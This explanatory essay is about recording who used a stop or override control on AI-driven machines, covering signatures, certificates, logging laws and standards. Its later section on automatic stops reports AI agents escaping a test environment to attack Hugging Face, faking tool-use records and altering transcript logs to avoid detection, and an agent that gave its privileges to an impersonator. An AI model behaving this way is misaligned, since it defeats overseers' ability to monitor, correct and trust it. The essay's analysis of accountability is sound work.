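# Recording who used a shutdown or override control: keys, logs and their limits

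## What it takes to say who used a stop or override control

Many automated machines, and a growing number of AI systems, have a control that lets a person halt them with a command called a stop, or shutdown. Some also have a control for an override, a command that replaces one of the system's decisions or suspends one of its safety limits. Attribution is a justified statement that a particular person gave a particular command. Investigators need it after an accident, and operators (people authorised to use these controls) need it if they are wrongly accused.

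A hypothetical warehouse has one control room, staffed in three eight-hour shifts, that supervises AI-driven robots. The room has a stop button on the wall and a console where an operator can override a robot's safety limits, such as its top speed near people. At 14:07, during the handover from the day shift to the evening shift, someone lifts the limit on robot 2, and the robot hits and injures a worker. Dana, from the day shift, is still in the room, and Eli, from the evening shift, has just sat down. Each says the other lifted the limit. The log has one line for the event: 14:07, robot 2, limit lifted, user Dana.

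An investigator can trace that line to Dana herself only if all six links between them hold. A credential here means whatever the control accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, card or cryptographic key. The log keeper is the person, company or machine that writes and stores the log.

| Link | What has to be true | One way it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The person who acted is the credential's owner | Dana leaves the console without logging out, and Eli types under her name |
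| Credential | Nobody else holds a copy | Someone has copied Dana's card |
| Control | Every route to the limit passes the credential check | A service switch inside the robot lifts the limit and needs no credential |
| Command | The control sends what the operator chose | The screen shows robot 12 and the software sends the command to robot 2 |
| Log entry | The entry gives the right command, credential and time | The clock runs ten minutes fast: the true time was 13:57, before the handover |
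| Log keeper | The keeper hands over all that it recorded, unaltered | The warehouse company deletes a line before the investigator asks for the log |

An investigator who is 95 per cent sure of each of the six links, with independent doubts about each, is only about 74 per cent sure that all six hold. A perfect credential would remove the doubt about one link and raise that figure to about 77 per cent.

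The log keeper deserves some suspicion even where nobody has accused it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) models a system of public logs meant to expose companies that wrongly vouch for a website's identity. It shows that the basic system reliably identifies the guilty party only if the log is assumed to be kept honestly. Outsiders monitor those logs continuously, whereas the warehouse's log may sit on one company's server, and that company may be a defendant. The keeper can also be a machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, so a log of stops and overrides should not depend on the system that may have to be stopped.

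Even an unbroken chain shows only that Dana gave the command. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021), in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, separate identifying a misbehaving party from legal blame, which also requires intent and foreseeability. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) treats being a cause as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, since a faulty sensor can cause an accident but only a natural or legal person can answer for it. Dana may have had a good reason to lift the limit. The log line doesn't show whether she did, but investigators can hardly begin to ask about her reasons until they know that she was the one who acted.

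### Why a stop and an override need different proof

Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, without permission or expertise. Perez describes a morning in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. No identity check stood in anyone's way, so the case is not evidence that such checks cause delay. It is evidence that a stop can fail to come even when anyone present may give it, and a card reader in front of the button could only have made that likelier. (A stop that nobody gives also leaves no command to record, so a log of commands cannot show who stood by and did nothing.)

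Perez notes that someone can press the button without cause, and that the sudden halt can injure riders. A warehouse robot that freezes while holding a heavy load in the air can also be dangerous. These risks are a reason to find out who stopped a machine, but that can be done afterwards, since someone could die if the system delays a stop to check a password.

Unlike a delayed stop, a delayed override usually leaves a protection in place. If the control makes Eli wait thirty seconds while it checks who he is, the robot keeps to its limit for thirty seconds more. A wrongly granted override removes a protection that someone else may be relying on, and the worker in the aisle can't tell that it's gone. So it seems reasonable to require strong proof of identity before an override and none before a stop.

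Some overrides are as urgent as any stop. For example, if a robot has pinned someone against a shelf, the only way to free her may be to let its arm push past its force limit. Künnemann and colleagues discuss a comparable case from a hospital, where a doctor may need the data of another doctor's patient in an emergency. They say the doctor should get the data immediately and justify the request later. In their example, a trusted monitor executes only signed requests and records who made each one. This is usually called emergency access, or break-glass access, and it depends more on the record than an ordinary override does, because the review comes after the act.

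Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would classify checking credentials before an override as control, because the check acts before or during the event, and reading the log the next morning as oversight. They add that auditing a log for past errors helps only if the audit can establish what happened. Oversight cannot replace control where the damage is permanent. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system that detects misbehaving computers in a network by keeping secure records of their messages. They concede that accountability alone is not enough where a fault has serious and irrecoverable effects. Their example is a cash machine paying out money, but an injury to a worker would be more serious.

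### Hashes, shared secrets, signatures and certificates

Cryptography strengthens the middle of the chain, from the credential to the log entry. It does this mainly with four tools, and the message "override robot 2 at 14:07" can illustrate all of them.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short number, the hash, and always gives the same number for the same message. A toy version could add up the digits in the message, so "override robot 2 at 14:07" gives 2 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 7 = 14. If someone changes the time to 14:09, the hash becomes 16, and anyone who wrote down 14 beforehand can see that the message has changed. This toy version is useless in practice because "override robot 2 at 14:16" also gives 14. Haeberlen and colleagues assume a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, a second message with the same hash as a given message,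 or any two messages with the same hash. Tamper-evident logs link their entries with such hashes so that later changes can be detected. But computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can do it, and the hash doesn't show who sent the message.

A message authentication code adds a secret that the sender and the receiver share. In a toy version, the secret is 5 and the code is the sum of the secret and the hash, 5 + 14 = 19. The console sends the message with 19 attached. The robot's controller, which also holds the secret, repeats the sum, gets 19 and accepts the command. With a real code, an outsider who has seen many messages and their codes still cannot produce the right code for a new one. This protects the controller well, because a matching code shows that the command came from someone who holds the secret and that nobody altered it on the way.

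If Dana and Eli both hold the secret, the code cannot show which of them sent the command. It would be 19 in either case, so an investigator who thought the two equally likely before seeing the code should still think so afterwards. Giving Dana a secret that she shares only with the controller rules out Eli, but whoever runs the controller could also have made the code. An outside judge would have to learn the secret to check the code, and could then forge codes herself. In *AUC*, Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022) distinguish a verdict that a specific party misbehaved from the weaker verdict that at least one member of a group did. A shared secret can support only the weaker verdict, that the code came from Dana, Eli or the controller.

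What the investigator needs is something that one person can make and everyone can check. A digital signature has that property. Dana holds a secret number, her private key, and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version her private key is 7 and her public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, she raises the hash to the power of her private key and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

14⁷ mod 33 = 20

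The signature is 20. To check it, anyone can raise 20 to the power 3, which gives 8,000, and divide by 33. The remainder is 14, which matches the hash of the message, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the time to 14:09, the hash becomes 16 and the signature is no longer valid. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key from the public one by hand. The 1,024-bit keys that Haeberlen and colleagues used in 2007 have a number of about 300 digits in place of 33, and current practice is to use longer keys. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from a public key of that size on an ordinary computer.

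Künnemann and colleagues compress the whole idea into a single equation:

versig(pk(*x*), sig(*x*, *y*), *y*) = true

Here *x* is the private key, pk(*x*) the public key and *y* the message. The check succeeds when the signature on *y* comes from the key *x*, but nothing in the equation identifies the person who used the key. If Dana and Eli share one private key, a signature cannot distinguish between them, just as the shared secret could not.

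The public key 3 and 33 is also just a pair of numbers until someone ties it to a name with a certificate. A certificate is a short statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a given subject. Treitz models one as seven signed fields: the issuer, the subject, the subject's public key, the type of certificate, a serial number, and the times when its validity starts and ends. The warehouse's security office might issue one stating that the key 3 and 33 belongs to Dana from 1 January to 31 December. With a per-shift key, the certificate would be valid for only one shift.

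Anyone who accepts the certificate has to trust its issuer. A careless or dishonest security office could issue a second certificate in Dana's name for a key that someone else holds, and every signature made with that key would then pass verification as hers. This has happened on the web. Treitz recounts that certificate issuers there have repeatedly broken the rules against wrongly issued certificates, at worst allowing attackers to insert themselves between a visitor and a website.

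### Two tests for a scheme that names people

Computer scientists have tried to define what a scheme for assigning responsibility must achieve before anyone should rely on it. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition for protocols (fixed sets of rules for exchanging messages) that involve partly trusted parties such as notaries. They applied it to contract signing, voting and auctions, and found one of the protocols unusable in practice until they repaired it. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) describes the central part of the definition, a procedure called a judge that examines one run of the protocol and gives a verdict blaming particular parties. The designers decide in advance whom the judge may blame for which violation, and they write a separate judge for each protocol.

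In this literature, a scheme must never blame someone who behaved correctly, and it must always identify someone when a rule was broken. Graf, Küsters and colleagues call the first requirement fairness in *Accountable Bulletin Boards*. For the second, they require cryptographic evidence against at least one party who broke the rules, but not necessarily against every culprit, because some misbehaviour leaves nothing to observe.

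It is easy to avoid blaming the innocent or to always catch the culprit, but hard to do both. Recording no names avoids blaming the innocent, and blaming everyone on the shift roster always includes the culprit. Künnemann and colleagues quote earlier work that admits this problem. In its model, an auditor can catch every wrongdoer only by blaming everybody capable of dishonesty.

*PeerReview* calls the two tests accuracy and completeness. (A complete log, by contrast, is one that records every event it should.) Haeberlen and colleagues start with an ideal in which every correct computer exposes every faulty one, then weaken it. Their final guarantee covers only faults whose effects reach a correct computer, allows for delay, and may expose an accomplice instead of the original offender. They also separate exposure, which requires proof, from suspicion, which falls on a computer that has failed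 to acknowledge a message and lifts once it answers. A computer that is merely slow is therefore not exposed as faulty. A middle category like suspicion would suit Dana, whose name is on the entry while the other links remain unchecked.

Two of the limits they describe also apply to the control room. First, a computer's report of the outside world is hard to verify. A faulty weather station can report a light breeze as a gale, and a console can correctly sign a record that it received an override from Dana's session when Eli was the one typing. Second, the tests apply only to rules that somebody has written down. If the warehouse lets any operator lift any limit without giving a reason, the override at 14:07 broke no rule, however reckless it was, and neither test would flag it.

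A third limit comes from how a fair verdict is defined. In *AUC*, Graf and colleagues count a verdict as fair if the party it blames was corrupted, which generally means that an adversary had full control of that party. Künnemann and colleagues describe verification tools that register a party as corrupted once its secrets leak. Under these two definitions, if a thief signs with Dana's stolen key, Dana counts as corrupted and a verdict against her counts as fair. This convention is sensible for software, because a compromised component should be shut out, but it allows a person to be falsely accused. The mathematics protects Dana only while nobody else can use her private key. Establishing whether that was true at 14:07 requires evidence about people, cards and consoles, which a signature cannot provide.

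## What laws, standards and developers ask to be recorded

Whether the warehouse has to log Dana's name depends on the rules that apply to it. Most of the texts below require a means of stopping a machine, but fewer require a record of the stop or override, and very few require that record to identify the person. A company may also fail to keep a record that the rules require.

### The EU AI Act

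The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These are the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and recruitment, and AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The duties on stopping and logging do not apply yet. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

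Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to build it so that the person overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. That person must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor how the system works in use. A stop or an override would usually qualify, since the operator presumably had a reason for it. But the article mentions neither, and it has no general requirement that log entries identify the operator. Zhao also complains that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as the claim that a person approved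 every email an AI agent sent.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. The log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 bars the deployer (the organisation using the system) from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

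So the drafters knew how to require names, and they required them for people who approve a match but not for people who stop a machine. A lawyer could argue that the general duty covers names anyway, because a log that doesn't show whether Dana or Eli acted is a poor basis for monitoring. The narrower reading, that the duty doesn't cover names, seems to fit the text better. The purposes in Article 12 mostly concern how the system behaves, and someone can often judge that without knowing which employee was at the console.

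Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the warehouse company kept its logs only for the minimum period, the entry for 14:07 could be deleted before the injured worker had found a lawyer. If the robot's manufacturer hosts the logs on its own servers, the warehouse company may have no logs under its control to keep.

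Two other duties in Article 26 could also produce useful records. Deployers must assign oversight to particular people, so the warehouse would have a list of who was entitled to act during each shift. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. The notice would identify the company that suspended the system, but not necessarily the employee who did it. As Perez notes, none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

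### Three American bills

American bills come closer to regulating the act of stopping a system. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing outputs, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system and offer it to others. It would not cover the warehouse company, but it might cover the company whose model steers the robots.

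The bill also requires records. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and telemetry (data about its operation), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary would report to Congress on the decision behind the order, each action ordered and the company concerned.

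As introduced, the bill does not require a record of which person operated the control. The company provides the confirmation, and the report to Congress covers the company. The duty to preserve telemetry arises only after an official order, so this clause would not require a company that shut down its own model without such an order to preserve anything.

The user's name could still enter the record. The bill doesn't define telemetry, so a regulator could read the word to include the console log that shows who was signed in. The Secretary could also subpoena documents and testimony, and could ask the staff who used the control. But the Secretary can only obtain records that somebody made, and the staff may disagree, as Dana and Eli do.

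Two of the bill's definitions would be hard to apply without names. Sabotage of a "lawful instruction" to shut a system down counts as a serious incident. To decide whether an instruction was lawful, an investigator would normally need to know who gave it and whether that person had the authority. It is also a serious incident if an AI system pursues an unintended goal by altering its safety restrictions without the authorisation of its developer or operator. If a restriction is removed and nobody has recorded which person, if any, removed it, the investigator can't tell whether the system did so or an employee used an override, and so may not know whether this kind of incident happened.

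Perez, writing on 4 October 2026, lists the bill as referred to a House subcommittee and not enacted. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes two further House bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards for controlling AI agents, so any duty to record names might come from those standards. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. The Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name on 16 September. ITPro does not report that any of these bills has passed, and expects it could be months before the president signs one.

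### Standards for machines, computers and markets

Machine-safety standards mostly address whether the stop works. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action start the stop and that the stop override all other machine functions, as Perez quotes it. Having to swipe a card first would add a second action. The standard does not require a record of who pressed the stop.

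IEC 61511 is the standard for automatic safety systems in process plants such as refineries and chemical plants. In these systems, sensors detect a dangerous condition and valves automatically bring the plant to a safe state. Technicians sometimes have to bypass part of the system, for instance to test a sensor, and such a bypass counts as an override here. The standard requires a key lock or password on the bypass switch to prevent unauthorised use. This requirement restricts access but may do little to identify who used the switch. If the key hangs in a control room cabinet, a turned switch shows only that someone with access to the cabinet turned it.

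Computer-security standards are the ones that ask for names. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that US federal agencies draw on, contains four measures that fit the warehouse's problem closely:

- Audited override lets specified people override automated access controls under specified conditions, and the system records that they did so.
- Non-repudiation requires evidence that a particular individual, or a process acting for that individual, performed an action, so that Dana could not credibly deny it later.
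- Protection of audit information guards the logs and the logging tools against unauthorised access, alteration and deletion.
- Individual authentication requires each person to prove who they are before using a shared account, so that a control room with one common login can still tell its staff apart.

An agency does not have to adopt everything in the catalogue. NIST groups the measures into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Non-repudiation appears only in the high baseline. Audited override appears in none, so an agency would have to choose to add it. The catalogue also treats stopping differently from ISO 13850. NIST's measure on emergency power switches requires agencies to place the switches where authorised staff can reach them and to protect them against unauthorised activation. That may be sensible in a locked server room, where cutting the power can do a lot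 of damage, but it would be a poor rule for a machine that can crush a passer-by.

IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, addresses both accountability and the need to act quickly in an emergency. It calls for a control system that can determine whether a given person took a particular action. It also provides for a supervisor to override normal access rights for a limited time, as a form of emergency access, and for dual approval of actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. A system can enforce dual approval by requiring cryptographic signatures from a quorum. But the standard's guidance warns against dual approval where safety requires an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown. The standard adds that access controls must not prevent essential functions from working, and that recording operators' actions must not noticeably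 delay the system. A designer who follows it would therefore log an emergency stop without making the stop wait for the log entry.

Financial regulation links stopping to identification more closely than any of these. RTS 6, the EU's technical rule for firms that trade by algorithm, requires each firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. For that purpose, the firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. A firm that knows which orders came from a faulty algorithm can then cancel those and leave the rest. The provision covers who was responsible for the orders, but it doesn't require the firm to record who used the kill function.

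| Text | Means of stopping | Record of its use | Name of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | General event log | Only people who verify biometric matches |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Required | Confirmation and telemetry, after an official order | Not required |
| ISO 13850 | Required | Not required | Not required |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Emergency power switches | Audited override, if the agency selects it | Non-repudiation, in the high baseline |
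| IEC 62443 | Access checks must not block essential functions | Operators' actions | Required where the target security level calls for it |
| RTS 6 | Kill function | Origin of each order | Trader, desk or client behind the order, not the user of the kill function |

Standards for AI agents are still in draft. Zhao examines a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It would require audit records that make tampering evident, and it distinguishes confirmation from authorisation. In Zhao's invented example, an AI agent at a firm emails a document to a journalist after someone clicks to confirm in the agent's chat window. The agent logs the click under the account of an employee, Alvarez, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no permission on file that covers the email. The click shows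 that the interface recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but the draft says such clicks "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

The same distinction would help at the warehouse, where the console might log that "user Dana" clicked to accept a lifted limit. A stronger record would come from a separate system that had given Dana permission, before the command ran, to lift that limit on that robot. According to Zhao, the draft has a gap here because its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but omit details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum could show that someone had lifted a limit, but not on which robot.

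### What Perez's survey and incident count add

These examples could be unrepresentative, but Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven. The forty were laws and regulations in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, international principles, technical standards and the policies of AI developers. Three of the seven are aimed at a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean statute on information services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four are about suspending a service or revoking a right to use it.

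Perez did not count duties to record who stopped a system, but his account suggests they are likely to be rare. He finds that, with one partial exception, none of the instruments specifies what must be preserved when a system stops. The exception is China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services, which require a provider that limits or stops its service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. The Korean statute lets the head of any central government agency ask another agency, the provider or a user for an emergency shutdown. It doesn't specify who acts on the request, so a useful record would have to identify both the official who asked and the person who complied.

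Developers' own policies add little. Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model but not for halting one already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard goes further by requiring that the people responsible for oversight be able to understand when and how to interrupt a system, and that developers document how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere. Perez reads even this standard as assuming that a way to stop the system exists, without requiring anyone to build it.

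Perez also studied what happened in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models from rival companies independently coded 1,400 incidents under rules that he had written in advance, and he set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Of the remaining 1,213, 972 (80 per cent) involved no stop. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a private institution's own decision, such as withdrawing a product (76)
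- a government agency or other executive body (58)
- a court (41)
- a platform or other infrastructure provider (34)
- a technical cutoff inside the system (32)

Institutions made 209 of the 241 stops. For most of these, the records that show who ordered the stop are court orders, agency decisions and company minutes rather than logs of button presses, and they can be incomplete too. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so he had to rely largely on Anthropic's description, which is the best public account of who ordered the stop.

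The 80 per cent figure may overstate the share of all AI failures that nobody stops, because the database collects reports of things that went wrong and is less likely to include a stop that quietly prevented harm. The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on the kind of stop in 80 per cent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed the coding of five. His coding scheme has a field for the actor that triggered each stop, but he did not score it separately, so the study gives no figure for how often the public record identifies that actor.

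Perez's best-known finding is that in 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was legal authority rather than technology. That count depends partly on a rule that classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 51 to 13 for physical harms and by 30 to 5 for AI agents, though these subgroups are small and Perez calls the breakdown exploratory. The warehouse's robots belong with the physical cases, where usually nothing could have stopped the machine in time. Such a machine needs a working stop before anyone decides how to log its use.

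### Stops that anyone present can use

Perez proposes that where an AI agent controls physical equipment, the law should require a clearly marked manual control that lets anyone present start a safe stop without credentials or technical knowledge. In one of his scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. The child could not stop the oven if the control required a login.

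He also insists that stop commands must be authenticated, because a system that obeys any plausible request is easy to hijack. He cites a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

The two demands are compatible if the rule depends on how the command arrives. Someone who presses the button on the warehouse wall has to be in the building, which narrows down who it could be and exposes them to whatever the robots do next. A command sent over the network could come from anywhere and could stop every robot at once. The case for an open stop is therefore strong for a button that a person must physically reach, but much weaker for a remote command. Checking who sent a remote command need not delay an emergency stop, because an operator can sign in at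 the start of the shift.

Perez acknowledges that an open button "defeats attribution", because when everyone can press it, it may be impossible to establish afterwards who did. This also affects people other than the one who pressed it. Perez cites *Holzhauer v. Saks*, a 1997 case in which a rider was injured when a department store's escalator stopped suddenly. Maryland's highest court declined to infer that the store had been negligent. Anyone could have pressed the button, so the stop alone was not enough to infer that the store was at fault.

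A credential is only one way to identify someone. Surveillance video from the Somerville station showed riders passing the trapped man, so a camera can capture even a failure to press the button. In the warehouse, a camera over the wall button and the shift roster would probably identify whoever pressed it, because the staff know one another by sight. In a public station, the same footage might show only a stranger's face. Other records can supply much of the identifying information missing from a stop control that requires no credential, but they work best where few people have access.

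Another reply is that the law can punish misuse. London's transport byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system without reasonable cause, and under a British rulebook of 1933, the train alarm handle itself carried notice of a £5 penalty for improper use. Misuse has continued despite such penalties. Greater Anglia, a British operator, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. The railway also has to find the person before they can be fined, and Perez gives no figure for how often it does.

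Those numbers work out at about 19 minutes of delay per malicious activation. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston ran a campaign about its buttons after the death of the man trapped in Somerville. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes, though one rescue cannot prove that the campaign worked. An unexplained halt usually does far less harm than a stop button that nobody dares or knows how to use, so it seems right to accept some anonymous stops. The risk of injury from a sudden halt is a reason to put a camera near the button and to make the halt as gentle as the danger allows.

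### When no person pressed anything

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), when OpenAI's monitoring detects a possible problem with one of its AI systems, an automated alert pages researchers and security engineers. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they pause the activity. The company's stated goal for severe problems is fully autonomous shutdown, in which no person would trigger the stop. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show how often responders meet the deadline.

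Under the 30-minute rule, activity stops when people have found no reason to let it continue, so the most informative record may be of the alerts that did not lead to a stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the House, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the evaluations had been allowed to continue each time. If so, a log of who pressed stop would have been empty on both dates. A more useful log would show who received each alert, when they looked at it, what they checked and who decided to carry on. A paging system can record all of this automatically.

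Even when such records exist, outsiders may not be able to see them. Casar complains that OpenAI did not release the logs he asked for. OpenAI instead pointed to published reports, including research by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Casar objects that these investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the agents had been using message boards since May. He is one side of a dispute, and there can be reason to withhold logs of an attack, because they can contain details that would help other attackers. Still, his complaint shows how hard it is to rely on logs kept by an organisation whose own conduct is in question.

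Casar's letter cites the investigators' finding that agents faked records of their tool use and tried to alter transcript logs to avoid detection. An entry reading "stopped automatically" is weak evidence if the system being stopped could have written it. Even an unaltered log may leave out events.

The log entry for an automatic stop should therefore record that the stop was automatic, along with the sensor reading and the version of the rule that triggered it. Suppose a sensor in the warehouse halts robot 7 at two in the morning while Eli is signed in at the console. Software that stamps every event with the current user would falsely attribute the stop to Eli. With the correct entry, an investigator can trace who set the threshold, who approved the rule and who was on call. RTS 6 already does something similar by requiring a firm to identify both the algorithm and the trader, desk or client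 responsible for an order.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a fuller record for AI agents that defend computer networks. The record of each action would include the versions of the model, prompt and policy that produced it. Overrides, halts and any emergency access would go into a log that the agent cannot rewrite. The proposal also divides the evidence by role, with the organisation using the agent keeping acknowledgements of alerts and records of halts, and the vendor keeping records of model and policy versions. The paper applies the proposal to two imagined failures but does not test it on a working system. Identifying a person from a record kept by role would also require a duty roster.

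It is harder to record who stopped a machine when it stops because someone did nothing. Perez discusses proposals for AI chips that keep working only while a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Such a chip could stop because someone deliberately refused the renewal, someone forgot it or the connection failed. A log of commands would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the body responsible for renewals would have to record each decision, including refusals, with the name of the official who made it.

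The log should name whoever restarts a robot, even when no one is named for the stop. Perez finds no instrument that settles who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. But whoever restarts robot 7 after an automatic halt is setting aside a protection that had just taken effect, much like someone who lifts a speed limit. A restart rarely has to be decided within seconds, so the warehouse can require a strong credential and a reason before the robot moves.

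## What a personal key proves, and what rotation and per-shift issue add

Suppose the warehouse goes further than most of these rules require and gives each operator a personal signing key. The entry for 14:07 now carries a signature that verifies with Dana's public key. This is stronger evidence than a user name in a log, but it doesn't prove that Dana was the person who used the key.

Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if an attacker who lacks the private key has only a negligible chance of signing a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on any other messages she chooses. If nobody can do this, whoever signed "override robot 2 at 14:07" as Dana had the use of Dana's private key.

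Several stories fit that fact. Dana may have lifted the limit herself. Eli may have used the device that holds her key while she was packing her bag, or a thief may have had a copy. Dana may also have signed something she never meant to sign, because the console displayed robot 12 and passed her key a message about robot 2. The definition doesn't count this last case as a forgery, since it lets the attacker obtain signatures on messages of her choice. A longer key makes none of these stories less likely. (A small screen on the key device itself would help against the faulty console, because Dana could read the command there before approving it.)

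### What a signed command has to contain

A signature protects only what is in the message. If the message leaves out a detail, people can argue about that detail later, and sometimes they can reuse the whole message for another purpose. A full command for 14:07 might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Raise the speed limit from 0.5 to 2 metres per second | Someone presents approval of a small increase as approval of a large one |
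| Target | Robot 2 | The same signature works on robot 12 |
| Time | 14:07:12, expires after 30 seconds | A delayed command takes effect when the aisle is no longer empty |
| One-time number | 58213, sent by the robot's controller | Someone records the command and sends it again |
| Reason | Pallet blocking aisle 4 | Dana can think of a reason after the accident |
| Key identifier | Dana, day shift, 3 March | The investigator has to guess which public key to use |

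When an operator opens the override screen, the controller sends a one-time number, a random number it has never used before. The key device signs this number along with the rest of the command, and the controller accepts each number only once. Without the one-time number, someone who had recorded Dana's command could resend it before it expired, and the signature would still be valid.

A signed reason is only Dana's claim, but it fixes what she claimed before she knew anyone would be hurt. In an emergency, she could choose a reason from a short list and sign a fuller explanation later as a separate entry.

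*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list for AI agents that call outside software. It describes each call by the chain of people and programs whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the permission, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. The chain matters when an AI system stands between the operator and the robot. If Dana tells an assistant to clear aisle 4, and the assistant decides to lift the limit on robot 2, it may sign the command with its own key. That signature doesn't show whether Dana approved lifting the limit.

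A note in the assistant's own log that Dana clicked to confirm is a weak substitute for her approval. Zhao's invented firm has much better records for one of its emails. At 10:02:11, the firm's authorisation server recorded that Alvarez had approved a grant specifying one recipient and the hash of one attachment. Four seconds later, the mail gateway delivered a file with that hash to that recipient. If the agent had changed the file or the address, the records would not have matched. The grant is stronger than a click because it is bound to the command's arguments and the agent didn't write it.

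Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories, one in which a person approved the action and one in which nobody did. If only the agent and the team that runs it record approvals, both histories can leave identical records, so no reliable rule can conclude from those records that a person approved. Zhao also assumes that when an independent server records an approval under a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder. In the warehouse, that assumption is in dispute. A grant for robot 2 at 2 metres per second would show exactly what someone approved under Dana's account, but Eli could have been the one who approved it.

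### Issuing a key for one shift

The warehouse could issue a per-shift key to Eli like this:

1. Shortly before 14:00, Eli goes to the security office, where a colleague checks his face against his staff record and hands him a hardware token, a device about the size of a door key.
2. The token generates a new key pair. It gives out the public key and keeps the private one inside.
3. The office signs a certificate that ties the public key to Eli from 14:00 to 22:15.
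4. For each command, Eli touches the token or enters a PIN, and the token signs.
5. From 14:00 to 14:15 the robots' controllers accept both Dana's key and Eli's, so that somebody can act throughout the handover. After 14:15 they reject Dana's.
6. If Eli reports the token missing, the office revokes the certificate, and the controllers reject the key from then on.
7. After the shift, the token erases the private key, and the office archives the public key and the certificate.

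The rest of the procedure depends on the first step. If the office hands Eli a token registered to Dana, every signature he makes will name her, and no later check will reveal the mistake. The certificate also doesn't establish what Eli is allowed to do. Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Ten Risks of PKI*, point out that when cryptographers call a certificate issuer "trusted", they mean only that it handles its own private keys well, not that it has the authority to grant a particular permission. The security office may know who Eli is without knowing whether he is competent to lift a robot's speed limit, so the controllers also need a list of permissions from someone who does know.

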